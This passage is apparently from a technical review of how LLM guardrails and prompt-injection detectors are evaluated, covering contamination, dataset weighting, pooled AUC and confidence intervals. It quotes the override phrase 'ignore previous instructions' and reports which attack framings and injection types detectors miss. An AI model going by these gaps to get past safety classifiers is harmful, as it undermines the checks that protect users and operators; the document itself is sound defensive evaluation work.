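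Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but it classified only 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly (33.8%, with a 95% interval of about 27% to 42%). Chance can't explain a drop that large. Young suggests that the guardrail may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them, but acknowledges that the test can't prove contamination.

Part of the drop in accuracy for other guardrails comes from the share of harmless prompts, which is 38% in the public set but only 7% in the new one. A guardrail that rarely flags anything will therefore score much higher accuracy on the public set. The recall figures below, calculated from Young's published accuracies, remove this effect because they cover only harmful prompts. They are ranges because Young does not report separate results for the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

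| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

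Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, although it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's recall (the share of harmful prompts it caught) fell by at least 53 points, so its drop reflects a real decline in detection.

Granite Guardian 3.2 caught only half of the harmful prompts in either set. Young reports that it allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts, which implies that about 38% got no readable verdict. Young names it as the best at generalising because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, but a small drop from such a low starting score is not a reason to choose it. In 11.1% of all its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

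### Contamination or harder prompts

The new prompts differ from the public ones in framing as well as age. A typical JailbreakBench prompt is an outright request for a phishing email, while one of Young's is a question about how ransomware encrypts files, supposedly for a cybersecurity thesis. Whatever its training data, a guardrail could miss the second prompt because it is hard to distinguish from a real student's question.

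Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. In another, listed as a social engineering attack, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Young reports very high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89), but this shows only that they applied the same rules, and the guardrails may have been built to follow different ones. Qwen3Guard's safety policy has categories such as violence, illegal acts and self-harm, but none that obviously covers a refund request.

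Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others would block. On the original Aegis benchmark, the 8B model's F1 is 91.4% if "controversial" counts as unsafe and 76.0% if it counts as safe. Young's paper does not explain how it scored this label. Borderline requests are most likely to receive it, so the scoring choice could have changed the 33.8% considerably.

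To separate contamination from difficulty, a tester would need to vary the age of the prompts and their kind independently, as Zhang and colleagues did with attack templates and content. Young's test fills only two of the four cells for Qwen3Guard:

| | Public before the guardrail's training | Written after its training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests and familiar jailbreaks | 90–91% caught | Not tested |
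| Mostly research and business framings | Not tested | 29–36% caught |

The top-right cell is the most useful to fill. The tester would write new requests and jailbreaks in the style of the public ones, under the same labelling rules. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of these too, the new framings would be the likely cause of the drop. If it caught only 60%, familiarity with the public prompts would explain much of the difference. About 200 prompts in each cell would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

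Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. A guardrail released before the public prompts can't have trained on them, so if it also did worse on the new prompts, the new prompts are probably harder. Rewording the public prompts would test whether a guardrail had memorised their exact text, as distinct from having trained on similar requests. Each cell also needs harmless prompts in the same style.

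Even a clean result would apply only to guardrails trained before the tester published the new prompts, because later guardrails can train on them. Goehausen and Sousa plan to test on attacks created after the underlying models' training cutoffs. They would have to repeat this test with new attacks for each new generation of models.

### An F1 of zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report a larger drop for ProtectAI v2, a released prompt-injection detector. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The first set partly overlaps public data, because the model that wrote it may have reproduced known attacks. Neves and colleagues treat the difference as evidence of memorisation.

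An F1 of zero means that the detector caught none of the harmful prompts. False alarms make no difference to a score of zero, and here only 1% of the harmless prompts raised one. The result also depends on the threshold. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged all 200 would have an F1 of 0.667:

F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100 + 0) = 0.667

Neves and colleagues describe their figures as the best F1 over a range of thresholds. But a low enough threshold flags every prompt, which gives an F1 of 0.667, so the best F1 can't be lower than that. The reported F1 of zero must come from a fixed threshold or from a range that didn't go low enough. ProtectAI's AUC on the same prompts was 0.600, so it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones slightly more often than chance would.

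JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests with no injection or jailbreak wrapped around them, which could explain the zero without memorisation. Fomin found that ProtectAI v2 also caught 0.0% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, although it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks. The 50-prompt set contains injections and jailbreaks, which the detector was built to find. Neves and colleagues therefore changed the task along with the degree of overlap, and they did not compare the 50 prompts with ProtectAI's training data.

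The F1 of their own detector, GuardNet, fell from 0.92 to 0.71 between the same two sets. The 0.92 was measured at a threshold of 0.65. At the default of 0.5, F1 on the same 50 prompts was 0.77, so most of the apparent drop disappears. The 0.71 is also only slightly better than the score from flagging every prompt, and GuardNet wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless prompts in that set.

### Meta's private test set

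A guardrail's developer knows what it was trained on and can choose test data from elsewhere. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested PromptGuard 2, Meta's jailbreak detector, on a private benchmark of attacks and harmless prompts, all from datasets they had not used in training. They combined several datasets because they found that individual ones often lacked variety, and they machine-translated the English prompts into eight other languages. The labels depend on whether a prompt uses a jailbreak technique, not on whether its subject is harmful.

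| Detector | AUC, English | Recall at 1% false positives, English | AUC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 0.98 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

PromptGuard 1 and the larger PromptGuard 2 model have nearly the same English AUC, but the latter catches more than four times as many attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. This suggests that PromptGuard 1 gave a small share of harmless prompts higher scores than most attacks. For PromptGuard 2, Chennabasappa and colleagues changed the training objective to penalise overconfident mistakes on harmless text, which may explain the improvement. They also changed the training data and narrowed the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new objective.

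Meta reports no competitors' scores on this benchmark because it chose the data to be out-of-distribution for PromptGuard in particular. A rival might have trained on some of the same datasets and so have an unfair advantage. This caution is sensible, but it leaves readers with no other score to compare with the 97.5%. The paper does not name the datasets or give their sizes, so nobody outside Meta can check for near-copies or judge how different the test attacks are from the training attacks.

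PromptGuard 2 scores much lower in outside tests. Liu found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the larger version caught 69.4% of injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs and 10.4% of those in BIPIA. Much of the gap may be due to its narrower scope. PromptGuard 1 tried to detect attempts to redirect a model more generally, which caused too many false alarms, so Meta limited the second version to explicit jailbreak techniques such as "ignore previous instructions". Many of BIPIA's injections simply ask for an unrelated task. The 97.5% comes from new examples of the attacks Meta chose to target, while the outside tests include many other kinds.

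### Released guardrails against a held-out probe

Fomin compared released guardrails with the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Each guardrail ran at its normal setting, and Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold until the probe wrongly flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the guardrail. The table pairs ProtectAI v2 with the closest available setting of the probe.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Extraction attempts caught |
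|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 4.2% | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Each guardrail does badly on at least some attacks outside its main task. Llama Guard, which screens conversations for harmful content, beats the probe by more than 33 points on plain harmful requests but catches fewer than 30% of jailbreaks or indirect injections. ProtectAI does well on jailbreaks but badly on plain harmful requests. At a 3% false-positive rate, the probe doesn't fail completely in any category, but it misses more than a third of the attacks in each.

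At matched false-positive rates, the probe beats Llama Guard on indirect injections but loses to PromptGuard 2, which caught 37.3% to the probe's 20.5%. Fomin's summary that the probe leads the guardrails on these attacks is therefore only partly correct. At PromptGuard 2's strict setting, the probe also loses to it on jailbreaks and extraction attempts. An operator who can tolerate only four false alarms in a thousand would probably prefer PromptGuard 2 for everything except plain harmful requests, where both do poorly.

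The perfect scores on extraction attempts need a control. Fomin passed each whole conversation to PromptGuard 2 as plain text, including the shared system prompt about a secret password, so the guardrail may have flagged the system prompt's wording in every example, regardless of what the user wrote. A perfect score is also suspicious because, according to HiddenLayer, some of Mosscap's prompts are benign. Pairing the same system prompt with innocent questions would show whether the system prompt alone triggers the guardrail.

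### Whether the comparison is fair

Training on the rest of Fomin's corpus gives the probe a clear advantage, because it learns Fomin's definition of a malicious prompt and often sees related attacks. The guardrails' developers trained them under their own definitions, and Fomin used the guardrails without adapting them. Fine-tuning each guardrail on the same folds would remove this advantage, but the experiment would no longer test the released product.

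The guardrails may have an advantage of their own, because they could have been trained on the test datasets. LODO rules this out for the probe's training but not for the pretraining of its underlying language model. According to Liu, Llama-3.1-8B's training data ends in December 2023, so it could include older datasets but not LLMail, which Microsoft's researchers described in 2025. Nobody has measured either bias, so they may not cancel out.

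How Fomin formatted the guardrails' inputs also matters. Llama Guard's format has no place for a system prompt, so Fomin put that text at the start of the user's message. Fomin left PromptGuard 2 out of the InjecAgent test because it can't represent tool definitions, but wrote out whole conversations as plain text for ProtectAI. Meta designed PromptGuard 2 to scan tool outputs as ordinary text, so giving it only the tool output would have been closer to its intended use. For emails and web pages, giving the guardrail only that content would likewise be closer to that use, because it doesn't need to check the surrounding task instructions.

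Matching false-positive rates is fairer than comparing default thresholds, but the match holds only for the five all-benign datasets in the corpus. Fomin set the probe's threshold using its held-out scores on those same datasets, which an operator could not do for future traffic. PromptGuard 2 also produces a continuous score, so a tester could lower its threshold until it flagged 3% of harmless prompts. Comparing it with the probe at several false-positive rates would show whether PromptGuard 2 leads only at very strict settings.

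An operator can also combine two classifiers by flagging every prompt that either one flags. Combining Llama Guard with the probe at its 3% setting would catch at least 97.4% of the harmful requests, 55.6% of the jailbreaks and 60.4% of the indirect injections in Fomin's corpus. It would wrongly flag between 3% and 6% of the harmless prompts, depending on how many of them both classifiers flag. At its default threshold, the probe alone flags 6.8% of harmless prompts and catches 69.7% of harmful requests, but it catches more jailbreaks (71.2%) and indirect injections (66.7%) than the pair's guaranteed minimum.

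## How unequal dataset sizes change the average

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test gives a separate result for each dataset, and combining these into one figure requires deciding how much weight each dataset gets. In the 29-dataset test in *Latent Undertow*, that decision determines which of five probes looks best. A probe called MultiMax has the highest accuracy when all examples are weighted equally, but an attention probe does when all datasets are. A third probe has the highest pooled AUC.

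The smallest dataset has 25 scam scenarios and the largest, BIPIA, has 15,000 examples, out of 168,440 in total. Nine datasets are all malicious, 13 are all benign and seven contain both classes. The probes all read the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B but use the tokens of the user's message differently:

- The linear probe reads only the last token.
- The mean linear probe averages the activations of the last 16 tokens.
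- The MLP, a small neural network, processes every token and averages the results.
- The attention probe also processes every token but learns to give some of them more weight.
- MultiMax processes every token and keeps the highest values instead of an average.

### Three ways to combine the results

Suppose there are K held-out datasets. Dataset i has nᵢ examples, and the classifier trained without it labels a share aᵢ of them correctly. The two averages of accuracy are

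sample-weighted average = Σ nᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢ

equal-weight average = Σ aᵢ / K

The sample-weighted average gives BIPIA 8.9% of the weight and the scam scenarios 0.015%. The equal-weight average gives each of them 3.4%.

AUC needs both classes, so *Latent Undertow* computes it only on the seven mixed datasets. Let mᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers of malicious and benign examples in dataset i. Let Aᵢⱼ be the probability that a random malicious example from dataset i scores higher than a random benign one from dataset j, where each score comes from the classifier that did not train on that example's dataset. Then

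mean AUC = average of Aᵢᵢ over the mixed datasets

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ mᵢbⱼAᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ mᵢ × Σⱼ bⱼ)

Mean AUC compares examples only within a dataset. Pooled AUC compares every malicious example with every benign one, wherever they come from.

The sample-weighted accuracies and both AUCs in the table come from the paper. The counts and equal-weight averages are calculated from the paper's accuracies for the individual datasets, and the counts are approximate because those accuracies are rounded.

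| Probe | Correct, of 168,440 | Sample-weighted accuracy | Equal-weight accuracy | Mean AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 130,500 | 77.5% | 76.9% | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| Mean linear | 134,800 | 80.0% | 78.2% | 0.863 | **0.845** |
| MLP | 134,500 | 79.8% | 76.6% | 0.844 | 0.747 |
| Attention | 136,400 | 81.0% | **81.3%** | **0.918** | 0.810 |
| MultiMax | 138,300 | **82.1%** | 79.6% | 0.879 | 0.839 |

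MultiMax, for example, has a sample-weighted average of 138,300 / 168,440 = 82.1%. Its 29 accuracies add up to 2,308.1, so its equal-weight average is 2,308.1 / 29 = 79.6%.

### Single datasets that decide the ranking

A few datasets account for most of the differences between the probes. The table gives the published accuracy on some of them.

| Dataset | Examples | Linear | Attention | MultiMax |
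|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (95% malicious) | 15,000 | 40.4% | 36.7% | 58.5% |
| LLMail (all malicious) | 10,000 | 79.0% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| Enron (all benign) | 10,000 | 74.5% | 65.1% | 86.8% |
| OpenOrca (all benign) | 10,000 | 60.9% | 96.2% | 87.7% |
| AgentDojo (99% malicious) | 5,000 | 21.7% | 77.5% | 28.4% |
| xLAM (all benign) | 5,000 | 7.3% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| InjecAgent (all malicious) | 1,020 | 100.0% | 56.1% | 6.6% |

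MultiMax labels about 2,000 more examples correctly than the attention probe. It is ahead by about 3,300 on BIPIA and 2,200 on Enron, and behind by about 2,500 on AgentDojo. Leaving either BIPIA or Enron out of the average would put the attention probe first.

The attention probe's lead under equal weights is just as fragile, because it depends on InjecAgent, which supplies 0.6% of the examples. The attention probe caught 56.1% of the attacks in that dataset, while MultiMax caught 6.6%. Without InjecAgent, both probes average 82.2%.

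MultiMax leads the linear probe by 4.6 points, or about 7,800 examples, but most of that lead comes from two datasets. About 4,600 of the examples come from xLAM, a set of harmless tool-use requests, and another 2,700 from OpenOrca. Across the other 27 datasets, large gains and losses nearly cancel out. MultiMax gains about 2,700 examples on BIPIA and 2,200 on Mosscap, and loses about 5,700 on LLMail.

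Leaving out both xLAM and OpenOrca changes the whole sample-weighted ranking. The MLP comes first with 82.0%, followed by mean linear (81.6%), MultiMax (81.2%) and linear (80.9%). The attention probe drops from second on the full corpus to last, with 79.4%.

xLAM is still worth keeping, because a guardrail for agents has to let harmless tool requests through. But its 5,000 examples behave almost like a single one, because each probe accepts or rejects nearly all of them. The MLP labels 0.2% of them correctly and the linear probe 7.3%, while attention and MultiMax are both above 99%. This moves the sample-weighted average by up to three points.

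### Attacks caught and false alarms

32% of the examples are malicious, so a classifier that flags nothing would have a sample-weighted accuracy of 68%. Its equal-weight accuracy would be about 55%, because benign examples make up a smaller share of the average dataset than of the corpus. A low false-positive rate therefore raises sample-weighted accuracy more than it raises equal-weight accuracy.

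Looking at the single-class datasets separately shows how much this matters. These figures are again computed from the published accuracies:

| | Linear | Mean linear | MLP | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, by example | 78.9% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Attacks caught, by dataset | 81.3% | 76.2% | 69.3% | 74.9% | 71.3% |
| Benign wrongly flagged, by example | 16.0% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
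| Benign wrongly flagged, by dataset | 21.9% | 19.3% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 11.1% |

Of the five probes, the linear probe has the lowest sample-weighted accuracy but the highest recall on the nine all-malicious datasets. MultiMax has the highest sample-weighted accuracy but the lowest recall on those datasets when each example counts equally. Someone who wants a probe to catch attacks could therefore choose the wrong one by relying on sample-weighted accuracy.

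The linear probe's advantage in recall also comes from one dataset. LLMail and Mosscap together supply 80% of the examples in the all-malicious group, and the linear probe catches 79.0% of LLMail against MultiMax's 22.4%. On the other eight datasets, MultiMax catches 89.0% of the attacks and the linear probe 78.9%. When every dataset is weighted equally, the linear probe's lead depends on InjecAgent. Without InjecAgent, MultiMax is slightly ahead, 79.4% to 79.0%.

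The linear probe also flags more than twice as many benign examples as MultiMax, so part of its higher recall may come from flagging more examples overall. *Latent Undertow* compared the probes on the seven mixed datasets, setting a new threshold for each dataset to give a 1% false-positive rate. The linear probe then had the lowest average recall, at 38.9%, and the attention probe had the highest, at 46.3%.

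Even the 38.9% average depends on how the datasets are weighted. The linear probe caught 93.5% of the attacks in SafeGuard but 2.4% in BIPIA and 0.5% in AgentDojo. BIPIA and AgentDojo contain about 65% of the attacks in the seven datasets, so the probe caught about 19% of all the attacks.

### What each average estimates

*Latent Undertow* does not report an equal-weight average of accuracy. The paper argues that sampling noise on the smallest datasets would dominate this average, and that the average would not clearly describe accuracy on any population of inputs.

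Each example affects the equal-weight average more in a small dataset than in a large one. One more error on the 25 scam scenarios lowers the average by 0.14 points, as much as 600 more errors on BIPIA. If a probe would catch half of all such scams, its result on 25 of them would have a standard error of 10 points. Averaging over 29 datasets reduces that to about 0.3 points, much less than the attention probe's lead of 1.7 points. The choice of datasets is a larger source of uncertainty than the number of examples in the smallest one.

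Noise is a more serious problem when the tester averages AUCs. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the activity of chemical compounds, describes a test with AUCs of 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56 on three folds. The fold with an AUC of 0.00 was so small and unbalanced that a random classifier's AUC on it would have a standard deviation of 0.41. The mean of 0.42 gives that fold the same weight as each of the others. In *Latent Undertow*, AgentDojo has one seventh of the weight in the mean AUC but only about 50 benign examples.

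The sample-weighted average has a clear interpretation only if the corpus resembles some real population, and here the dataset sizes come mostly from sampling limits. The test uses 10,000 of OpenOrca's roughly 3 million examples. If it used all 3 million and left the other datasets unchanged, OpenOrca would have 95% of the weight, and the average would mostly measure false positives on OpenOrca.

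The equal-weight average depends instead on what counts as a dataset. *Latent Undertow* lists the same source repository for two of its sets of Python exercises. If both come from that repository, it counts twice. Splitting BIPIA into three datasets, as discussed earlier, would nearly triple its weight.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial on cross-validation, recommend deciding first what will be new when the model is in use. An operator who knows the mix of incoming text can weight each kind of text by its share of traffic, separately for attacks and benign inputs:

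expected recall = Σ wᵢ × recall on dataset i, with the weights wᵢ adding up to 1

An average that weights every dataset equally is better suited to estimating how a classifier will do on the next collection of attacks, because that collection is one more dataset. The sample-weighted average measures only how often the classifiers made errors on this corpus.

Testers can also report both averages, as Goehausen and Sousa do for Gate AI. They treat a large difference between the two as a sign that results vary across sources. *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, reports results for each dataset alongside the combined ones because its test set is imbalanced, with 41,981 attacks and 5,630 benign examples.

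### Pooling scores from different classifiers

A LODO test trains a new classifier for each fold, and nothing forces these classifiers to use the same scale. Suppose two folds give these scores:

| | Malicious | Benign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Fold B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |

Each classifier ranks its own examples perfectly, so the mean AUC is 1.00. Pooling creates 16 pairs, and in four of them a malicious example from fold B scores below a benign one from fold A. The pooled AUC is therefore 12/16 = 0.75. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) points out that merging scores this way assumes the classifiers are calibrated.

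Pooling can also raise the AUC. Nearly all the examples in BIPIA and AgentDojo are malicious, so a probe that gave everything in them a high score would rank their attacks above benign prompts from other datasets, even if it couldn't tell attacks from benign text within either dataset.

Most of the comparisons in a pooled AUC are between examples from different datasets. In the seven mixed datasets of *Latent Undertow*, only about 12% of the pairs of malicious and benign examples come from the same dataset. Pairs of a BIPIA attack and a SafeGuard benign prompt alone make up about 18% of all pairs.

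Pooled AUC is lower than mean AUC by 0.018 for both linear probes, 0.040 for MultiMax, 0.097 for the MLP and 0.108 for the attention probe. *Latent Undertow* discusses the MLP's drop from 0.844 to 0.747 and suggests that non-linear probes rank examples well within a fold but produce scores that are not comparable across folds.

That is plausible, but the comparison also changes how much each dataset counts. BIPIA counts for one seventh of the mean AUC, but its attacks make up almost half of the malicious examples in the pooled AUC. A probe that ranks BIPIA's attacks poorly would therefore have a lower pooled AUC even if every fold used the same scale. To isolate the effect of scale, a tester could weight each within-dataset AUC by mᵢbᵢ, average them, and compare the result with the AUC for pairs from different datasets. Differences in difficulty between datasets would still affect that comparison,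 so a better test would use the same classifier to score both examples in each pair.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a well-understood cause of incomparable scores in tests that hold out one example at a time. Holding out a malicious example slightly lowers the share of malicious examples in the training data, and holding out a benign one raises it. Classifiers tend to give scores close to the average label in their training data, so a held-out malicious example gets a slightly lower score than it otherwise would. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

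The bias is usually smaller with larger folds, because their class balance is closer to that of the whole dataset, but an unbalanced fold can still cause it. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) tested classifiers that use eye movements to distinguish native from non-native readers. With shuffled labels, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 when the folds had different class balances and 0.48 to 0.49 when the balances matched.

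Single-class datasets create very unbalanced folds. In Fomin's 18-dataset corpus, 47% of the examples are malicious. Removing BIPIA lowers that share to 39%, and removing Enron raises it to 52%. But Fomin gives the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove much of this bias. *Latent Undertow* also weights the classes equally, but its MLP and attention probes still have large gaps between mean and pooled AUC, so class balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

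A tester can avoid the problem by having the same classifier score both examples in every pair. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes how to do this for individual examples, by holding out one malicious and one benign example together. For whole datasets, the tester would hold out an attack dataset and a benign dataset together, much as Narendra does. Fomin's corpus has six all-malicious and five all-benign datasets, so testing every malicious-benign pair would mean training 30 classifiers.

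### How much of the headline gap pooling could explain

Fomin's LODO AUC of 0.912 is pooled over all 17 folds and is 8.4 points below the cross-validation figure. Only about 2% of the pairs used to compute it contain two examples from the same dataset.

Two comparisons suggest that pooling lowers such figures by 2 or 3 points. The linear probe in *Latent Undertow*, which uses the same language model and layer, loses 1.8 points when pooled, which would be about a fifth of Fomin's gap. Fomin's probe on sparse-autoencoder features has a mean AUC of 0.867 on the mixed datasets and a pooled AUC of 0.838 on the whole corpus. But these figures come from probes with different training settings and cover different datasets, so the 2.9-point difference is only a rough guide.

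For the main probe, pooling may even hide part of the fall in AUC. Fomin reports that AUC within the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard. For the mean of the six to match the pooled AUC of 0.912, the five datasets other than BIPIA would have to average 0.963. The probe's accuracy was below 80% on four of those five, so the mean is probably lower than the pooled AUC.

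The cross-validation AUC of 0.996 is also computed mostly from pairs of examples from different datasets, although each classifier in cross-validation scores examples from all of them. Telling a BIPIA attack from a Dolly instruction is easier than telling it from a clean BIPIA email. A fairer comparison would use the mean AUC within the mixed datasets for both tests, but Fomin does not report it for cross-validation.

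Accuracy on individual datasets avoids comparing scores from different classifiers, but it assumes that 0.5 is a suitable threshold in every fold. In the two-fold example above, a threshold of 0.5 flags everything in fold A and nothing in fold B, so accuracy is 50% in both despite the perfect AUCs. Some of the accuracy gaps of up to 25 points could have the same cause. Fomin found that using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA. On Jayavibhav, which has the largest accuracy gap, it lowered F1 by less than one point, so a badly placed threshold explains little of that gap.

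### BIPIA's influence in the 18-dataset study

BIPIA makes up 14% of Fomin's corpus. A one-point change in accuracy on BIPIA moves the sample-weighted average by 0.14 points, while the same change on AdvBench moves it by 0.005.

Even the average for a single kind of attack depends on how much weight BIPIA gets. Across the three indirect-injection datasets (BIPIA, LLMail and InjecAgent), the probe's accuracy is about 68% when every sample counts equally and about 78% when every dataset counts equally. Fomin's comparison of datasets and categories gives 62.3% for the same three datasets, which matches neither average.

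BIPIA also accounts for much of the difference between types of classifier. Fomin found that a probe on raw activations had a sample-weighted accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 74.5% for one on sparse-autoencoder features. On BIPIA alone, the two scored 63.1% and 26.1%. Without BIPIA, the averages would be 85.0% and 82.5%, so the raw probe's lead would shrink from about 7 points to 2.4.

Dataset sizes also affect Fomin's comparison of the raw probe with Latent Prototype Moderation (LPM), a simple method that labels an input according to whether its activations are closer to the average malicious example or the average benign one. Weighted by sample, LPM scored 76.0%, almost 6 points below the raw probe. The raw probe's lead comes entirely from BIPIA and LLMail. On the other 15 datasets, LPM has a sample-weighted accuracy of 89.5% and the raw probe 86.7%. LPM was more accurate on nine of the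 17 datasets, and with equal weights the two are almost level (82.6% for LPM and 82.4% for the raw probe).

The 12.5-point gap in accuracy on mixed datasets leaves out BIPIA. With BIPIA included, Fomin reports a gap of 41.1 points, which contradicts the main results. The probe's sample-weighted LODO accuracy on the six mixed datasets is 74.1%, so the gap could not exceed 25.9 points even if cross-validation accuracy were 100%.

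The 12.5-point figure lowers that limit further. LODO accuracy without BIPIA is 80.5%, which implies a cross-validation accuracy of about 93.0% on those five datasets. If cross-validation were perfect on BIPIA, the gap for all six would be

(15,000 × 36.9 + 25,992 × 12.5) / 40,992 = 21.4 points

A gap of 41.1 points would require accuracy on BIPIA of about 9% or lower, not 63.1%. Fomin got 7% to 8% on BIPIA with probes on layers 19 and 23, so the 41.1-point figure may come from a different setting. Either way, it should not be quoted as a result for the main probe.

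### Holding out a large dataset also shrinks the training data

Dataset size affects the classifiers as well as the average. Holding out BIPIA removes about 14,300 of the 49,100 malicious examples in Fomin's corpus, or 29%, while holding out HarmBench removes 0.8%. Accuracy on BIPIA could therefore be low because its attacks are hard to recognise or because the probe had fewer attacks to learn from.

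Removing BIPIA leaves about 34,800 attacks, which is a lot for a linear probe. The bigger problem is probably that BIPIA supplies 56% of the indirect injections, so removing it changes the kinds of attack the probe learns about. Training on less data doesn't always lower accuracy, since the probe did better on LLMail when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing from training.

Lower caps would make the folds more alike, but the probe would train on much less data. With at most 1,000 examples from each dataset, Fomin's corpus would shrink to about 15,500 examples, and the largest dataset would be 2.5 times the size of the smallest instead of 37.5 times. Holding out BIPIA would then remove about 12% of the attacks. A tester who wants to keep the training data can cap only the test sets. The datasets would then count more equally in the average, but the training sets would still differ in size.

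Capping the number of examples from each test set can also change the ranking. With a cap of 1,000, the accuracies published in *Latent Undertow* would put the attention probe ahead of MultiMax, by 80.0% to 78.3%. Choosing a cap is therefore another way of choosing weights, and testers should set it before they see the results.

The tester can train on the same numbers of malicious and benign examples in every fold, as Narendra does. In Fomin's corpus, every fold could have about 34,800 malicious and 45,900 benign training examples. Repeating the test with half as many would show whether training size affects accuracy. If accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench hardly changed, losing 29% of the attacks would be unlikely to explain a poor result on BIPIA. Even with equal sizes, the BIPIA fold's training data would still lack kinds of attack that the other folds include.

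Fomin's reweighting of the training examples doesn't remove the confound in the BIPIA fold, because it can't replace a missing dataset. The two schemes that favour small datasets slightly lowered the overall LODO result, but the scoring may have put them at a disadvantage. If the overall result is the sample-weighted average that Fomin uses elsewhere, it mostly measures performance on large datasets. An improvement on HarmBench from 42.8% to 62.8% would add less than 0.1 points to that average but 1.2 points to the equal-weight one. Publishing the accuracy on each dataset before and after reweighting would show whether the small datasets gained anything.

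## How much a handful of datasets can establish

Fomin reports a pooled AUC of 0.912 on 17 held-out datasets, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915. The same probe's accuracy on individual datasets ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%. The interval is so narrow because it accounts only for the slight change expected from drawing other prompts from the same datasets. Using other datasets could change the result a great deal.

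### Two terms in the variance

Suppose a tester averages accuracy over K held-out datasets with equal weights, and dataset i has nᵢ prompts and accuracy aᵢ. The variance of the average is roughly

variance = τ²/K + (1/K²) Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)/nᵢ

where τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between datasets. The second term comes from sampling prompts within each dataset, and it shrinks as the datasets get larger. The first term shrinks only as the number of datasets grows.

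*Latent Undertow* tests five probes on 29 datasets. The attention probe's mean accuracy, with each dataset weighted equally, is 81.3%, and the standard deviation across datasets is 26 points. That standard deviation includes both sampling noise and real differences between datasets, so dividing it by √29 gives a standard error that covers both, 4.9 points. The 95% interval is therefore 81.3% plus or minus 10 points. Across all five probes, the standard deviations are 25 to 30 points and the margins are 9.5 to 11.5 points.

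Prompt sampling adds almost nothing to this uncertainty. The second term alone would give the attention probe a standard error of about 0.14 points. Using ten times as many prompts from every dataset would leave the margin at 10 points, but halving the margin would take about 116 datasets.

The interval for recall is even wider because fewer datasets contribute to it. On the nine all-malicious datasets, the attention probe's mean recall is 75%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 98%. This symmetric interval is only approximate, since many of the results are near 100% and a few are far below, but no method could estimate the mean precisely from nine results this scattered.

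Comparisons between classifiers are more precise because both classifiers are tested on the same datasets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models on each question instead of comparing their averages, and the same approach works with datasets. The attention probe leads MultiMax by 1.7 points on the equal-weight average. The margin of error on that lead would be about 14.5 points if the two averages were treated as unrelated, but using the 29 per-dataset differences reduces it to 5.7. Zero is still well inside the interval. Reducing the margin to 1.7 points would take about 300 datasets if the differences kept varying this much.

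### Which question each interval answers

Fomin's interval comes from DeLong's method, which treats every example as an independent draw. The interval estimates how much the AUC would vary if the same 17 classifiers scored new prompts from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, but not how well the probe would do on an eighteenth dataset.

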